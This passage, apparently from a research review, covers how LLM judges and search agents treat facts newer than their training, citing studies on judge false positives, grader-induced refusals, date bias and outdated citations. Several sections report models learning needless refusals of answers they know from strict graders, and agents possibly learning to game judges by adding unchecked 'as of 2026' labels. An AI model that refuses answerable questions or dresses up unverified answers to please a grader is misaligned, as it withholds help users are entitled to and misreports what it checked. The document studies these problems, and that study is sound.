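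The judges understood the task, since their accuracy barely dropped when the replacement matched what they already believed. In a small check of 50 examples, *Task Matters* (2025) also found that GPT-4o tended to rely on its own memory when it disagreed with human markers.

A new chief executive is a more believable answer than a random name, and GPT-4o still graded 89.6% of answers correctly when the replacements were believable. Newer judges and those that reason before answering did better. GPT-5 lost 2.4 points with random names and 0.3 with believable ones. Qwen-3-30B lost 28.4 points with random names, but a version that reasons first lost only 3.8. Detailed instructions and worked examples didn't solve the problem for the judges that had it.

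Clear marking criteria can work very well for recent facts. The judge in *BlindToChange* (2026) used written criteria for events after the reported cutoff of every tested model. A person who marked 800 of the same responses without seeing the judge's verdicts disagreed with it on six.

### Real papers that look invented

Without a reference, an unfamiliar fact can look like a false one. Kim, Brendel and Reizinger (2026), in *HALLMARK*, asked twelve language models to decide whether bibliographic entries described real papers. The models had no search tools. One set of entries contained 300 real papers from 2024 and 2025 and 148 fabricated entries. The false-positive rate is the share of real papers that a model called fabricated, leaving out those on which it declined to decide:

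| Model | Training cutoff (some estimated) | Papers from 2021–2023 | Papers from 2024–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | By October 2025 | 7.2% | 7.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | By August 2025 | 12.7% | 12.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | January 2025 | 5.0% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | August 2025 | 22.8% | 41.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | January 2025 | 10.0% | 59.5% |
| GPT-5.1 | September 2024 | 41.1% | 75.9% |
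| DeepSeek-V3.2 | By October 2024 | 70.2% | 75.9% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | By August 2024 | 14.6% | 76.3% |
| Mistral Large | By mid-2025 | 25.0% | 79.3% |
| Qwen3-235B | June 2025 | 53.3% | 80.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | July 2024 | 62.3% | 85.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-235B | By June 2025 | 55.1% | 88.7% |

Eight of the twelve models rejected about 60% or more of the recent real papers. In a separate test, rewording the prompt moved a model's rejection rate by 10 to 37 points but hardly changed the order of the models.

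The cutoff explains part of this. GPT-5.1 rejected 56.2% of the papers from 2024 and 99.3% of those from 2025. GPT-5.4, whose training data ends about eleven months later, rejected 28.0% and 56.8%. But the two Gemini models have the same cutoff and very different rates, so other parts of a model's training matter too.

A judge doesn't necessarily reject papers it can't recall. Kim and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.7 the titles of 150 recent papers and asked who wrote them. It could answer for 29%, yet it had accepted 84% of the papers it couldn't recall. It wasn't accepting everything, because it caught 72% of the fabricated entries in the recent set. GPT-5.1 recalled none of the 150 papers and rejected 92% of them.

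Search tools can make matters worse if the judge treats a failed search as proof that an entry is wrong. On the older papers, Sonnet 4.6's false-positive rate rose from 12.7% to 43.1% when the model had a tool to look entries up in bibliographic databases. It tended to reject an entry as soon as one lookup found no match. Some of these databases take weeks or months to list a new preprint, so the same habit would cause a higher false-positive rate on recent papers.

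Kim and colleagues also tried adding a note to the prompts of four models, saying that the model's training data had a cutoff but not giving the date. They asked each model to answer "uncertain" if the paper might be newer than the cutoff or if it couldn't recall the paper with confidence.

| Model | False positives on recent papers, before | After the reminder | "Uncertain" on recent entries | "Uncertain" on old entries |
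|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 75.9% | 0.0% | 94.4% | 52.7% |
| Qwen3-235B | 80.9% | 0.0% | 99.8% | 95.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59.5% | 47.0% | 19.2% | 0.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 18.6% | 9.7% | 48.9% | 8.7% |

GPT-5.1's 0.0% covers only the entries it still judged, which were about 25 of the 448, real and fabricated together. It also abstained on more than half of the old entries. The note may have encouraged this, because it told the model to abstain on anything it couldn't recall, whatever its age. Sonnet 4.6 was more selective and mostly abstained on recent entries. (Its rate before the reminder is higher than in the first table because the researchers ran this trial two months later, and the model behind the same name had apparently changed.)

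A developer who used such a judge in training would have to decide how to score an "uncertain" verdict. If it counts as a rejection, the agent still loses its reward for correct answers about recent facts. If the developer drops the questions that receive this verdict, the agent gets no practice with recent facts.

### Eleven rejected capitals

Unlike Kim and colleagues, Yue and Vance (2026) trained models on their graders' verdicts, in the 814 training runs of *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*. The models in training, which they call students, were Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A student answered short factual questions from memory or replied "I don't know". It scored 1 if the grader accepted its answer, 0 if the grader rejected it, and 0.5 for "I don't know". If the grader accepts an answer with probability p, answering scores p on average, so it beats "I don't know" only when p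 is above 0.5.

The judges had no reference and gave each answer a probability of being correct. At the usual threshold of 0.5, they accepted too many wrong answers, and the students learned to answer nearly everything. So Yue and Vance also tried stricter thresholds. At the strictest, a judge accepted only 35% of the untrained student's answers.

For one judge, Qwen3.5-9B, this meant accepting only answers it scored above about 0.98. It scored "Rome" 0.96 as the capital of the Roman Republic, so "Rome" counted as wrong. The judge recognized the answer as correct, but its confidence was slightly lower for states that no longer exist.

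Llama's 750 training questions included 17 about the capitals of former states. Llama answered 12 of these correctly, but the judge rejected 11 of the correct answers. Yue and Vance then asked it for the capitals of 270 former states not in the training set. Llama could name 187 of these capitals before training, but after training it refused to answer for 98% of those 187. It refused for only about 1% of the present-day capitals it could name before training.

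Llama still had the knowledge after training. Before training, all 32 of its sampled answers gave Rome as the capital of the Roman Empire. Afterwards, its answer was "I don't know". When the researchers blocked that reply, it gave "Rome" again, along with the correct capital for 94% of the former states it had refused to answer about.

To check that the few rejections had caused this, Yue and Vance built a grader that copied another judge's verdicts and changed only the twelve about former states. Llama refused to name 31% of the capitals it had known when the grader rejected none of the twelve answers, 85% when it rejected four, and 97% when it rejected all twelve. With a more lenient grader, which accepted as many answers as the answer key did, the difference was even bigger, 5% versus 90%. Llama's overall rate of "I don't know" was 8% in one case and 6% in the other, so a developer who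 watched only that rate would have missed the change.

### Why some verdicts spread

Suppose a student attempts the Roman Republic question eight times, answering "Rome" six times and "I don't know" twice. If the judge rejects "Rome", the average reward is 0.125. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, each "Rome" has an advantage of −0.125 and each "I don't know" has an advantage of +0.375. If the judge accepts "Rome", both advantages change sign.

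The update also makes "I don't know" more likely after similar questions, and a model can easily recognise the words "capital of" followed by the name of a state that no longer exists. Yue and Vance tested this with artificial graders. When a grader rejected most correct answers to certain types of question, 77–87% of the effect carried over to new questions, compared with about 4% when it rejected a random half of the correct answers within every type.

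For the same reason, the effect of verdicts on single answers hardly carried over to new questions. One grader rewarded an arbitrary 35% of all wrong answers. After training, 83–85% of the students' wrong answers to training questions were ones this grader rewarded. On new questions the share was 35–36%, as expected by chance, because the students couldn't tell from a new question which wrong answers the grader would reward.

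Correct verdicts carried over to new questions no better than incorrect ones. Grading with an answer key or the much stronger Claude Sonnet 5.5 corrected only about one in a hundred of the student's answers to new questions. A reward can only reinforce answers that the student already gives, and the student has to answer new questions without the grader.

This is partly reassuring for outdated facts. A student rewarded for answering "Chriss" would probably memorise that answer for PayPal without giving more outdated answers about other companies. But these students saw only questions, while a search agent also sees pages and their dates. It could learn a rule such as "believe the older page" and apply it to questions it hasn't seen before.

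The students also refused more often than their judges' grading called for. Llama refused 62–95% of the former-state capitals that a strict judge would have accepted, depending on the judge. A majority vote of five judges didn't help, because the judges tended to reject the same answers. Judges with similar training cutoffs might likewise reject the same answers about recent events.

The students refused none of the capitals they had known when Sonnet 5.5 was the judge, or when the Qwen judge had the reference and kept its usual threshold. At the strictest threshold, however, Llama refused about 73% of the capitals it had known, even though the judge had the reference. Models can also learn to refuse from an answer key that is too narrow. On one question set, string matching rejected 37–39% of correct answers across all question types, and Llama learned to abstain on 70% of new questions.

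The problem extended beyond capitals to questions of the form "In what country is X?". Models trained with the strict judges refused to answer 83% of the questions that Llama had answered confidently and correctly. The refusal rate was 42% when training rejected answers at random just as often, and 3% when it used the answer key.

### From former states to recent events

A judge that doubts recent events could teach an agent to refuse questions about them in the same way. Yue and Vance didn't test this. Their judges doubted old states, and their students were small and had no search tool. The large losses occurred mostly with strict judges.

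The judge would have to reject most correct answers about recent events. Kim and colleagues' results make that plausible for some models, although they concern whether papers exist, not whether answers are right. The agent would also have to recognise which questions are about recent events. The year helps in "Who won the 2026 World Cup?", but "Who is PayPal's CEO?" reads the same whether or not the company has a new one. If the judge rejects only answers about companies with new CEOs, the effect on the agent might therefore generalise only weakly, as with random rejections, or the agent might become wary of every question about who holds a job.

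For this problem to occur, the training world must also contain facts newer than the judge's knowledge. A 2018 encyclopedia contains none for a judge trained in 2024, so an old judge is mainly a risk for developers who update their documents and questions but keep the same judge. If abstaining earns no more than a wrong answer, the agent may learn to give the older answer that the judge accepts instead of abstaining.

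Yue and Vance's remedy would fail on changed facts. They rewarded the student for the answer that most of its samples gave before training, and the student kept about nine in ten of the capitals. For PayPal, though, most samples from a model with an old cutoff would name Chriss.

### Judges that prefer answers labelled as new

Other experiments found that judges favoured answers labelled as recent. In *The Silent Judge*, Marioriyad, Rohban and Soleymani Baghshah (2025) showed GPT-4o 100 pairs of answers to everyday questions and asked which was better. Invented labels dated one answer in each pair to 2025 and the other to 1950. GPT-4o chose the first answer 72% of the time when it was labelled 2025 and 42% when it was labelled 1950. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, the figures were 58% and 42%. The date never appeared in either model's explanations of its choices.

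*The Judge Who Never Admits* (Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up study, tested six judges and found the same preference. Swapping the labels shifted Llama3-70B's choices by 37 percentage points on factual questions and Claude 3 Haiku's by 71 points on short stories. Two judges often mentioned the dates when judging factual questions, but this didn't remove the effect.

These results are compatible with HALLMARK's. A judge can prefer an ordinary explanation labeled "2025" without accepting anything unfamiliar, whereas a paper from 2025 has a title and authors that the judge may never have seen. A judge could easily prefer "new" answers in general and still reject a particular new fact. The 75-year gap is also extreme, and preferring the newer of two explanations can be sensible.

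These judges are all fairly old models, and such biases can be weaker in newer ones. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) found that this year's judges have almost lost the tendency to favour an answer because of its position, but are still affected by its tone and apparent authority.

If the preference for "new" has survived, it could teach an agent to make its answers look current. Yue and Vance found that when a grader rewarded long answers, students gave longer answers to new questions in all eight runs. An agent could likewise learn to add "as of 2026" to an answer it had never checked.

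### Checking whether a document is still current

A judge can check an answer against documents instead of its memory. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (Shah, Kakade and Patel, 2026) tested this with RFCs, the numbered documents that define many internet standards. It used 48 cases in which the official index records that one RFC replaced another. Each question asked which document specified a standard on a given date, and some answers cited an RFC that had already been replaced by then.

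The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of the old and the new document, without the sentences that announced the replacement. Four judges each caught between 31 and 46 of the 48 outdated citations from this information alone. They each caught 47 or 48 when they also had the correct entry from the index.

Shah and colleagues then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 outdated documents as "in force". The judges still had both documents in front of them, but they caught far fewer of these 24 errors:

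| Judge | Documents only | With the incomplete record | With the record and a warning that it is incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

Changing "in force" to "no replacement recorded", which was true, didn't restore the judges' performance. The warning worked for three judges, but it also brought back false alarms. Without a record, GPT-5.5 wrongly objected to 8 of 48 older documents that a newer one had amended but not replaced. With the record it objected to none, and with the warning added it objected to 8 again. The judges seem to have switched from trusting the record to trusting the documents, without weighing one against the other.

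A judge can catch outdated citations without comparing dates. In an earlier trial, Qwen 2.5 32B caught 42 of the 48, but it also rejected 43 of 48 answers that cited the same old documents for a date when they were still current. In training, a judge like this would punish correct answers about the past. Adding two worked examples to the prompt reduced the wrong rejections to 5.

Shah and colleagues deleted replacements at random, whereas a record last updated in 2025 lacks all the newest ones. A judge that relied on such a record would reward an agent for citing replaced documents, probably without comment, since the judges in the experiment passed nearly all the errors they missed without objection.

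## Tests with facts that changed or appeared after training

If an agent prefers outdated facts, the preference should appear when it is asked about facts that changed after its training ended. The agent may remember the old value, and the web contains both the old and the new one. Walters and colleagues, who recorded GPT-5.6 Luna's mistake about PayPal, collected 225 facts that changed after 16 February 2026, the latest training cutoff that developers report for the tested models. The facts cover official drug labels (62), company finances (52), athletes' clubs (47), deaths (43), senior company officers (13) and the classification of chemicals as carcinogens (8).

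### Search results and the pages behind them

In the main comparison, Luna and six configurations of openly available models chose from the same ten stored search results for each fact. The results always included a page with the current value, and every prompt stated the date. On open questions, such as which club Bernardo Silva plays for, the models were right in 85.8–95.4% of their answers. Without search, Luna was right in 23.3%.

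Models that generally rejected new information couldn't have scored this well. But the percentages leave out abstentions, which might reflect doubt. On the same questions, GLM-5.3-Flash gave 213 answers that counted and qwen3-8b gave only 155, probably mostly because qwen3-8b more often replied that it couldn't verify the answer.

The models gave outdated answers more often when they relied on the short extracts in search results. Across all types of prompt, they gave an outdated answer in 6.4% of the episodes where they opened no page and 1.3% of those where they opened and cited one. For the openly available models on sports questions, the figures were 20.2% and 2.1%. The extracts included the current club for 72% of the athletes and the old one for 70%, so a model that didn't open a page often had to choose between conflicting extracts.

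These percentages don't prove that reading prevents mistakes, because the models differ in other ways too. For example, qwen3-8b opened no page in 76% of episodes and was also the least accurate on open questions. Walters and colleagues therefore ran a more controlled test with 50 athletes who had changed clubs in 2026. They asked three models whether it was accurate that the athlete played for his former club, and counted how often the model said yes:

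| Model | No evidence | Search results to choose from | Current Wikipedia page in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| gemma-4-31b | 25 of 50 | 14 of 50 | 0 of 50 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 5 of 30 | 11 of 47 | 1 of 50 |
| qwen3-8b | 1 of 50 | 16 of 49 | 8 of 49 |

With search results, gemma-4-31b made 14 mistakes, all without opening a page. It made none when the page was already in the prompt, so the mistakes came from not reading the page. In contrast, qwen3-8b accepted the old claim far more often with search than with no evidence. Memory alone can't explain this difference, because the model's memory was the same in both cases. Perhaps it mostly declined to answer without evidence, and the old extracts then led it to accept the claim.

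The order of the text may also matter. An agent normally sees the question first and then many pages of retrieved text. Walters and colleagues took 157 tasks in which models had failed to find the one outdated line in a list of facts, and reran them with the question repeated after each opened page. The models then solved 41 of the tasks, although they might have solved some of these on a second attempt anyway.

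### How the old answer overtakes the new one

A language model processes text through a stack of layers and predicts the next word from the output of the last layer. A method called the logit lens treats an earlier layer's output as if it came from the last layer, which gives a rough idea of which answers the model ranks highest at that point. Walters and colleagues used this and a similar method to study what happens when a model has a page with the correct answer but gives the old one.

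Their prompts began with a list of facts about an athlete, one of which named his old club, and asked for his current club. A second version also included his current Wikipedia page. For the footballer Anthony Gordon, who had moved from Newcastle United to Barcelona, adding the page had these effects at layer 35 of qwen3-8b:

- Barcelona's score rose by 15.59.
- Newcastle's score fell by 5.96.
- Barcelona therefore gained 21.55 on Newcastle.

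The model answered Barcelona. Given the same prompt, gpt-oss-20b answered Newcastle.

Qwen3-8b kept the old club in 13 of 53 cases. In those cases, the new club typically ranked higher in the upper layers until the old one overtook it in the final layers. The same happened in gpt-oss-20b, which kept the old club in 34 of 57 cases. Gemma-4-31b kept the old club in only 9 of 71 cases, and in those the old club ranked higher throughout.

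The page had some effect even in the failures. In gemma-4-31b's failures, it raised the new club's score by 5.67 on average but lowered the old club's by only 0.48. In the successes, it raised the new club's score by 19.03 and lowered the old club's by 21.19. When they failed, the models therefore seem to have picked up the new answer without sufficiently suppressing the old one.

The prompt itself named the old club, so the old answer could have come from the prompt, from memory or from both. The result therefore may not show a contest between memory and evidence. The researchers also only observed the layers and didn't change them to see whether the answer changed.

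### Two answers in one memory

A model can hold both an old and a new answer even when it has no page to read. Hossain, Saha and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Right Knowledge, Wrong Answer*, using 8,746 cases in which a position such as head of government, chief executive or football coach changed hands. They tested four small models that had only been pretrained.

For each change, the researchers compared the probabilities a model gave to the old and new names. They counted a conflict if the model preferred the old name for a plain question ("Who is the chief executive of this company?") but the new one when the question included a suitable date. They also required the model to give the new name a reasonably high probability when the date was included, to exclude changes it hadn't learned about. Among the remaining records, the conflict rate ranged from 4.1% for the smallest model to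 10.3% for Llama-3.1-8B.

Putting a date in front of the plain question switched the answer to the new name in 61–81% of these conflicts. Asking for the current, most up-to-date fact did so in only 15–42%. "Current" may help much less than a date if the model can't determine which year it refers to. But the 61–81% figure is partly a result of how conflicts were defined, because a case only counted as one if a dated question had already produced the new name.

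Hossain and colleagues also ran the dated question, copied the model's internal state at one upper layer, and inserted it at the same layer while the model processed the plain question. At the most effective layer, this switched 72–85% of the answers. The result is stronger evidence than reading the layers alone, because changing the state changed the preferred answer.

Detecting such a conflict is much harder. A detector trained on the models' internal states scored between 0.47 and 0.66, where 0.5 is chance. The conflicts also concern the probabilities of two supplied names, and when the models could write freely, they often didn't name anyone.

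One of the four models was Qwen2.5-7B, the starting point for several of the search agents compared earlier, including Search-R1. It had a conflict rate of 7.1% without any reinforcement learning. So if a search agent favors an outdated name, that tendency may predate its training in a frozen world. Reinforcement learning could strengthen the tendency, weaken it or leave it unchanged.

### Correct evidence that doesn't convince

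The closest test of disbelief comes from fact-checking. In *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking*, Sun, Shang and colleagues (2026) collected 3,995 true claims about events from 2024 and 2025, after the training cutoffs of all seven models they tested. They kept only claims that the models had judged wrongly without evidence, then supplied correct evidence from the sources that Wikipedia cites and asked again.

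For comparison, they used older claims from public fact-checking collections. Here they also tried the reverse, giving a model false evidence against a verdict it had got right. The table includes only "confident" verdicts in its last three columns, meaning that the model gave the same verdict every time it judged the claim without evidence:

| Model | New events: still wrong with correct evidence | New events: confident errors corrected | Older claims: confident errors corrected | Older claims: confident correct verdicts kept despite false evidence |
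|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B | 2.7% | 94.8% | 30.8% | 30.0% |
| Qwen3-32B | 11.5% | 90.9% | 29.8% | 50.6% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 42.8% | 46.6% | 40.8% | 71.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 44.0% | 54.0% | 24.7% | 40.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 63.7% | 27.8% | 26.4% | 71.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73.6% | 28.7% | 43.7% | 56.3% |
| Phi-4 | 75.5% | 24.4% | 42.8% | 49.4% |

Phi-4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash repeated about three quarters of their errors about new events even when given the right evidence. They also accepted corrections less often for new events than for older claims, as one would expect of models that discount news from after their cutoff. In Kim and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Flash was also among the models that dismissed most of the recent scientific papers as fabricated.

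Llama3-8B accepted nearly all of the new evidence, but on older claims, false evidence overturned 70% of its confident correct verdicts. A developer who rewarded an agent only for accepting current pages could end up with one that also accepts false pages. DeepSeek-V3 had the best balance on the older claims, where correct evidence changed its wrong verdicts more often than false evidence changed its right ones.

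The new claims were all true, though, while the older ones included both true and false claims. A model that tends to call claims false would therefore seem to distrust new events specifically. Sun and colleagues found some sign of this tendency, in that most of the claims the models judged confidently and correctly were false. A fairer test would add false claims about new events and check whether the model rejects them more often than the true ones. The evidence for the new and older claims also came from different kinds of source.

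These results are also hard to attribute to training on a frozen search world. The models received the evidence directly instead of searching for it, and they ranged from accepting almost all of it to rejecting it often. Within the Llama3 family, the largest model balanced its own verdicts and the evidence much better than the smaller ones, so general ability matters too.

### The law that applied on the day

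*Asking For An Old Friend* (Prior, Schultz and Grabmair, 2026) used 312 questions about German statutes to test whether models apply the version that was in force on the relevant day. A language model wrote the questions, and legal experts accepted fewer than half of those it produced.

For 115 of the questions, the right answer depended on an amendment from after 1 November 2024. In one, a tenant objects by email in February 2025 to the termination of his lease. The objection is valid because the law has accepted emailed objections since 1 January 2025. Before that, he would have needed a signed letter.

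Prior and colleagues tested two models from memory, with web search, and with a collection of statutes filtered by date. In the filtered version, a program found the date in the question and removed every version of the law that wasn't in force on that day. The model then received paragraphs from what remained. The researchers tried two ways of choosing these paragraphs, which explains the ranges in the last column:

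| Model | Fully correct on | Memory | Web search | Filtered statutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Outcome of the case | 40.0% | 47.0% | 83.5% |
| ChatGPT-5.1 | Version of the law | 13.9% | 16.5% | 73.0–74.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Outcome of the case | 24.3% | 63.5% | 83.5–87.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Version of the law | 5.2% | 55.7% | 70.4–71.3% |

Many of the questions have only two possible outcomes, so guessing would often get about half of them right. Both models did worse than that when answering from memory. Claude did so partly because it declined to answer 22 questions, but ChatGPT-5.1 declined none. A model that confidently applies the old rule will do worse than chance on questions where the new rule reverses the result.

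Both models scored far higher with the filtered statutes. They could evidently apply a law newer than their training when given its text, so disbelief can't have been their main problem. The filter also meant they didn't have to choose between versions. With web access, they had to find the right version themselves, and ChatGPT-5.1 applied it barely more often than it did from memory. It may not have searched, may have found old pages, or may have ignored what it found, and the scores don't show which.

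The remaining 197 questions required an older version of the law. In one, a police officer orders a blood sample from a motorist in March 2017 without asking a judge. This was unlawful then, but an amendment that August allowed it. On the older-law questions that involve a single provision, the newer ChatGPT-5.2 got the outcome right 49.6% of the time from memory, 46.9% with web search and 72.6% with filtered statutes.

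With web search, the models scored 0.20–0.24 points higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, on cases from after October 2014 than on earlier ones. When they worked from memory or with the filtered statutes, the difference was not significant. Prior and colleagues attribute the gap to search engines favouring current versions of the law. If they are right, an agent can rely too much on new information as well as old, and its overuse of new information can come from the search engine rather than its training.

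### Facts too new and obscure to remember

Some newer tests use facts that a model is very unlikely to have learned. *LiveBrowseComp* (2026) contains 335 questions that each require at least one fact published in the 90 days before the test was built. The facts concern subjects such as minor films, software vulnerabilities, sports matches and earthquakes, and the researchers left out major news. The answer may still be old. For example, one question starts from a vulnerability published in 2026 and leads to a similar one from 2020, and the answer is that year.

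Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoBrowseComp*, automated the process with AI agents that searched the web for facts from 2026 and combined them into 400 English and 400 Chinese questions. Zhou, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Real-Time Question Answering via Executable Code Workflows*, introduced RT-QA, a set of 320 Chinese questions about topics such as recent temperatures and tomorrow's concerts. Each question comes with a program that visits a website and works out the correct answer at the time of the test, so the answers don't go out of date as a fixed answer key would.

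| Test | Age of the newest facts | Best score with search | Best score without search | People using web search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBrowseComp | Up to 90 days when built | 43.2% (GPT-5.4) | Below 2% | 31% |
| EvoBrowseComp, English | From 2026 | 46.2% (Claude Opus 4.8) | 9.0% | 24% |
| RT-QA | Current at the time of the test | 46.5% (Doubao-Seed-1.8) | Not reported | Not reported |

These scores are lower than the results on changed facts, but they reflect the difficulty of the questions more than disbelief. The first two tests are deliberately hard. Most people gave up after about two hours, and the best agents outperformed them.

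The more useful comparison in *LiveBrowseComp* is with results on BrowseComp, an established set of difficult search questions with fixed answers. The paper reports a drop of roughly 25–40 percentage points on the new questions, but its results for the eleven models show drops of 13.8 to 35.8 points. People solved almost the same share of both sets, 30% and 31%, so the new questions don't seem to be harder for someone who has to look everything up. Agents probably did better on BrowseComp because they could remember part of what they needed. Without any tools, one model answered 44.5% of the BrowseComp questions correctly in at least one of four attempts.

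Wang and colleagues also found that three models scored 23 to 28 points lower on the English questions than on BrowseComp. But they took the BrowseComp scores from the developers' reports and limited their own agents to 40 tool calls. DeepSeek-V4-Flash exceeded this limit on 75.5% of the English questions at its highest reasoning setting and scored 16.5%. At a lower setting, it exceeded the limit less often and scored 34.5%. Some of the drop may therefore have occurred because agents ran out of tool calls.

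Neither test can show whether agents prefer an outdated answer. *LiveBrowseComp* removed questions whose answers might change during the 90 days. Wang and colleagues discarded a question if more than 80% of trial answers were the same wrong answer, because they suspected that the question had two valid answers. This filter is sensible, but it would also remove a question on which nearly every agent gave the same outdated answer.

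### Guessing first and searching second

*LiveBrowseComp* suggests that agents often use search to confirm what they already believe. The paper tested this on BrowseComp-Plus, a version of the older BrowseComp test with a fixed document collection. For each search query, it checked whether the key information first appeared in a retrieved document or in the model's own reasoning. For every model, more than half of the queries started from the model's own reasoning, and the share rose above 60% later in the search.

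Even when the agents retrieved a document that supported the answer, the evidence appeared in their reasoning or answer within the next three rounds less than a third of the time.

In another experiment, the researchers removed all the documents that supported the correct answers and left only irrelevant or misleading ones. The six models answered an average of 26.1% of the questions correctly without search, but only 6.2% when they searched the remaining documents. A question counted as correct if at least one of four attempts succeeded.

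The paper treats both results as signs that agents depend on their own knowledge. The second result fits this interpretation rather badly, because an agent that relied firmly on its memory would have kept its correct answer when the search failed, but these agents usually abandoned it. The misleading documents may have led them to another answer, or they may have become less confident when they found no confirmation. The instructions also differed, since the models without tools had to commit to their best guess, while the search agents had to cross-check sources.

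Starting from a guess isn't necessarily bad either. A person identifying a film from four clues would probably think of a candidate and look it up. The habit becomes harmful when the agent searches only for evidence that supports its guess, as Luna did when it put Chriss's name into its query about PayPal.

### Losing track of the date

RT-QA is closer to everyday questions because many of its answers change from day to day. Zhou and colleagues classified more than 7,000 failed attempts. About 20% failed because the agent relied on search snippets without opening the page, and 15% because it read only part of the page. Another 20% involved mistakes with dates.

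In one of these, the agent had to find the city where an institute had opened in October 2025 and then list the exhibitions starting "this month" in that city's museum. The test took place in January 2026, and the agent's instructions included this date. The agent found the right city but then looked for exhibitions in October 2025. It had carried the date over from one step of the task to the next, so the error didn't come from a false memory or from a page it had reason to distrust.

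Qwen3-235B scored higher with better instructions about dates. It answered 16.0% of the questions correctly with the original prompt, 24.6% when the prompt emphasised current information, 28.2% when it also explained how to turn words like "yesterday" into dates, and 30.6% when it warned against confusing past dates with today's. Since only the prompt changed, the model must already have had some of the necessary skill.

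Zhou and colleagues also tested a stricter reminder on the two-step questions, where such mistakes were common. The score was 40.2% without the reminder on 15 January and 40.4% with it on 20 January. They take this as confirmation that poor handling of dates caused the errors, but two scores from different days can't show that the reminder helped.

### Three faults with the same wrong answer

An agent that still names Chriss as PayPal's chief executive in August 2026 may have failed to read the right page, trusted its memory over the page, or read the page and thought it was false. Developers need to know which, because each problem needs a different fix.

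Putting the page in the prompt is a good way to test whether a model makes mistakes because it didn't read the page. This eliminated gemma-4-31b's mistakes about athletes' clubs, so that model would probably benefit from training that rewards opening pages. It only halved qwen3-8b's mistakes. To find out why the rest remained, a researcher could ask the model what the page says and then, separately, whether the page is true. A model that reports the new club correctly but calls the page wrong is rejecting the evidence. If it calls the page true but still names the old club when asked an ordinary question, it is failing to use evidence it has accepted.

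Researchers also can't tell what a model remembers from the date of a fact. *FutureBench* (2026), a set of 3,629 questions about events before and after models' cutoffs, first tests each model without any supporting text, so that researchers can separate a model that holds a wrong belief from one that has none. The instructions in a prompt also affect what a test measures. In *Where and Why Search-Augmented LLMs Fail When Reasoning over Rapidly Evolving Knowledge* (2026), the prompt includes a warning that the documents conflict and an instruction to use their dates to find the latest value that still holds. This tests whether a model can compare dates when told to, but an agent in use has to do so without being told.

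These results suggest that models do not generally disbelieve new information. Search greatly improved answers about changed facts, the legal models applied new statutes when given them, and agents solved many questions about events from the previous three months. But some models rejected good evidence, as in the fact-checking test, so disbelief may be a problem for particular models or kinds of question.

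But Walters et al. and Zhou et al. told their models the date. Knowing the date removes much of the reason to doubt a surprising announcement, as the calculation with PayPal's notice showed, so these tests are weak evidence about agents that have the date wrong.

None of these studies isolates what reinforcement learning on an old snapshot contributes, because the models also differ in size, pretraining and much else.

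A more informative comparison could use the existing test. Walters and colleagues have published their facts and code, and developers have released both Search-R1 and the model it started from. Giving both models the same search results would show whether the agent became more or less likely to repeat an outdated value during training, but not whether the age of the 2018 encyclopedia caused the change.

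## What date models assume, in measurements and in use

An agent that has the date wrong can reject genuine news, so it matters what date agents assume when they aren't given one, and whether they act on a date they are given.

### A year inferred from verb tense

Asking a model what year it is works badly straight after pretraining, when it can only continue a text and hasn't yet learned to answer questions. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (van Adrichem, Bhaskar and colleagues, August 2026) uses verb tense instead. The researchers gave a model the start of a sentence, such as "In 1960 there", and measured the probability it assigned to different verbs as the next word. For 1960, the model predicts "was" or "were". As the year in the sentence gets later, "is", "are" and "will" become more probable. The researchers took the first year in which these three outweigh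 the two past forms as the model's current year.

Across 13 models that had only been pretrained, the assumed year differed from the training cutoff by 0.85 years on average. Eight models were one or two years early, four were right and one was a year late. An older method, which compares how well a model predicts texts from different dates, was off by 2.7 years. The tendency to be early makes sense, since people keep writing about events long after the year they happened, and the training data contains little about the last months before a cutoff.

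The year a model assumes seems to come from its pretraining text. OLMo2, a family of models with public training data, is pretrained in two stages, first on a large web collection and then on a smaller, curated one. The inferred year was 2021 or 2022 after the first stage, depending on the model's size, and 2023 or 2024 after the second. Counting how often each year appears with past and future verbs in the two collections gave a similar jump. Later training hardly changed the inferred year.

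Van Adrichem and colleagues also asked for the year directly, with ten differently worded prompts. After pretraining, the smaller OLMo2 model's answers averaged 2011, with a standard deviation of 15 years. After supervised fine-tuning on example conversations, it answered 2023, its cutoff year, every time. So the two methods agree to within about a year once a model is trained to answer questions. Two further methods, which tried to infer the year from a model's factual knowledge, gave no clear result.

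Although the two results agree, the models arrive at the year differently. Verb tense depends on a small part of the model's internal state at the position of the year in the sentence, and replacing that part with its counterpart from another sentence switches the tense. For the direct question, the researchers found no such location that stayed the same across different wordings.

### Moving the year by training and by prompting

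Van Adrichem and colleagues then changed the dates in the training material. Of these measurements, this one is the most relevant to the question of frozen worlds. They fine-tuned the smaller OLMo2 model eight times on the same conversations, each time shifting every number between 1000 and 9999 by a constant, so an example about 2023 might become one about 2005 or 2041.

| Year the shifted data implied | Year the model stated | Year inferred from verb tense |
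|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 1988 | 2020 |
| 2005 | 2005 | 2020 |
| 2008 | 2008 | 2020 |
| 2017 | 2017 | 2020 |
| 2029 | 2030 | 2029 |
| 2041 | 2041 | 2040 |
| 2058 | 2058 | 2050 |
| 2223 | 2223 | 2022 |

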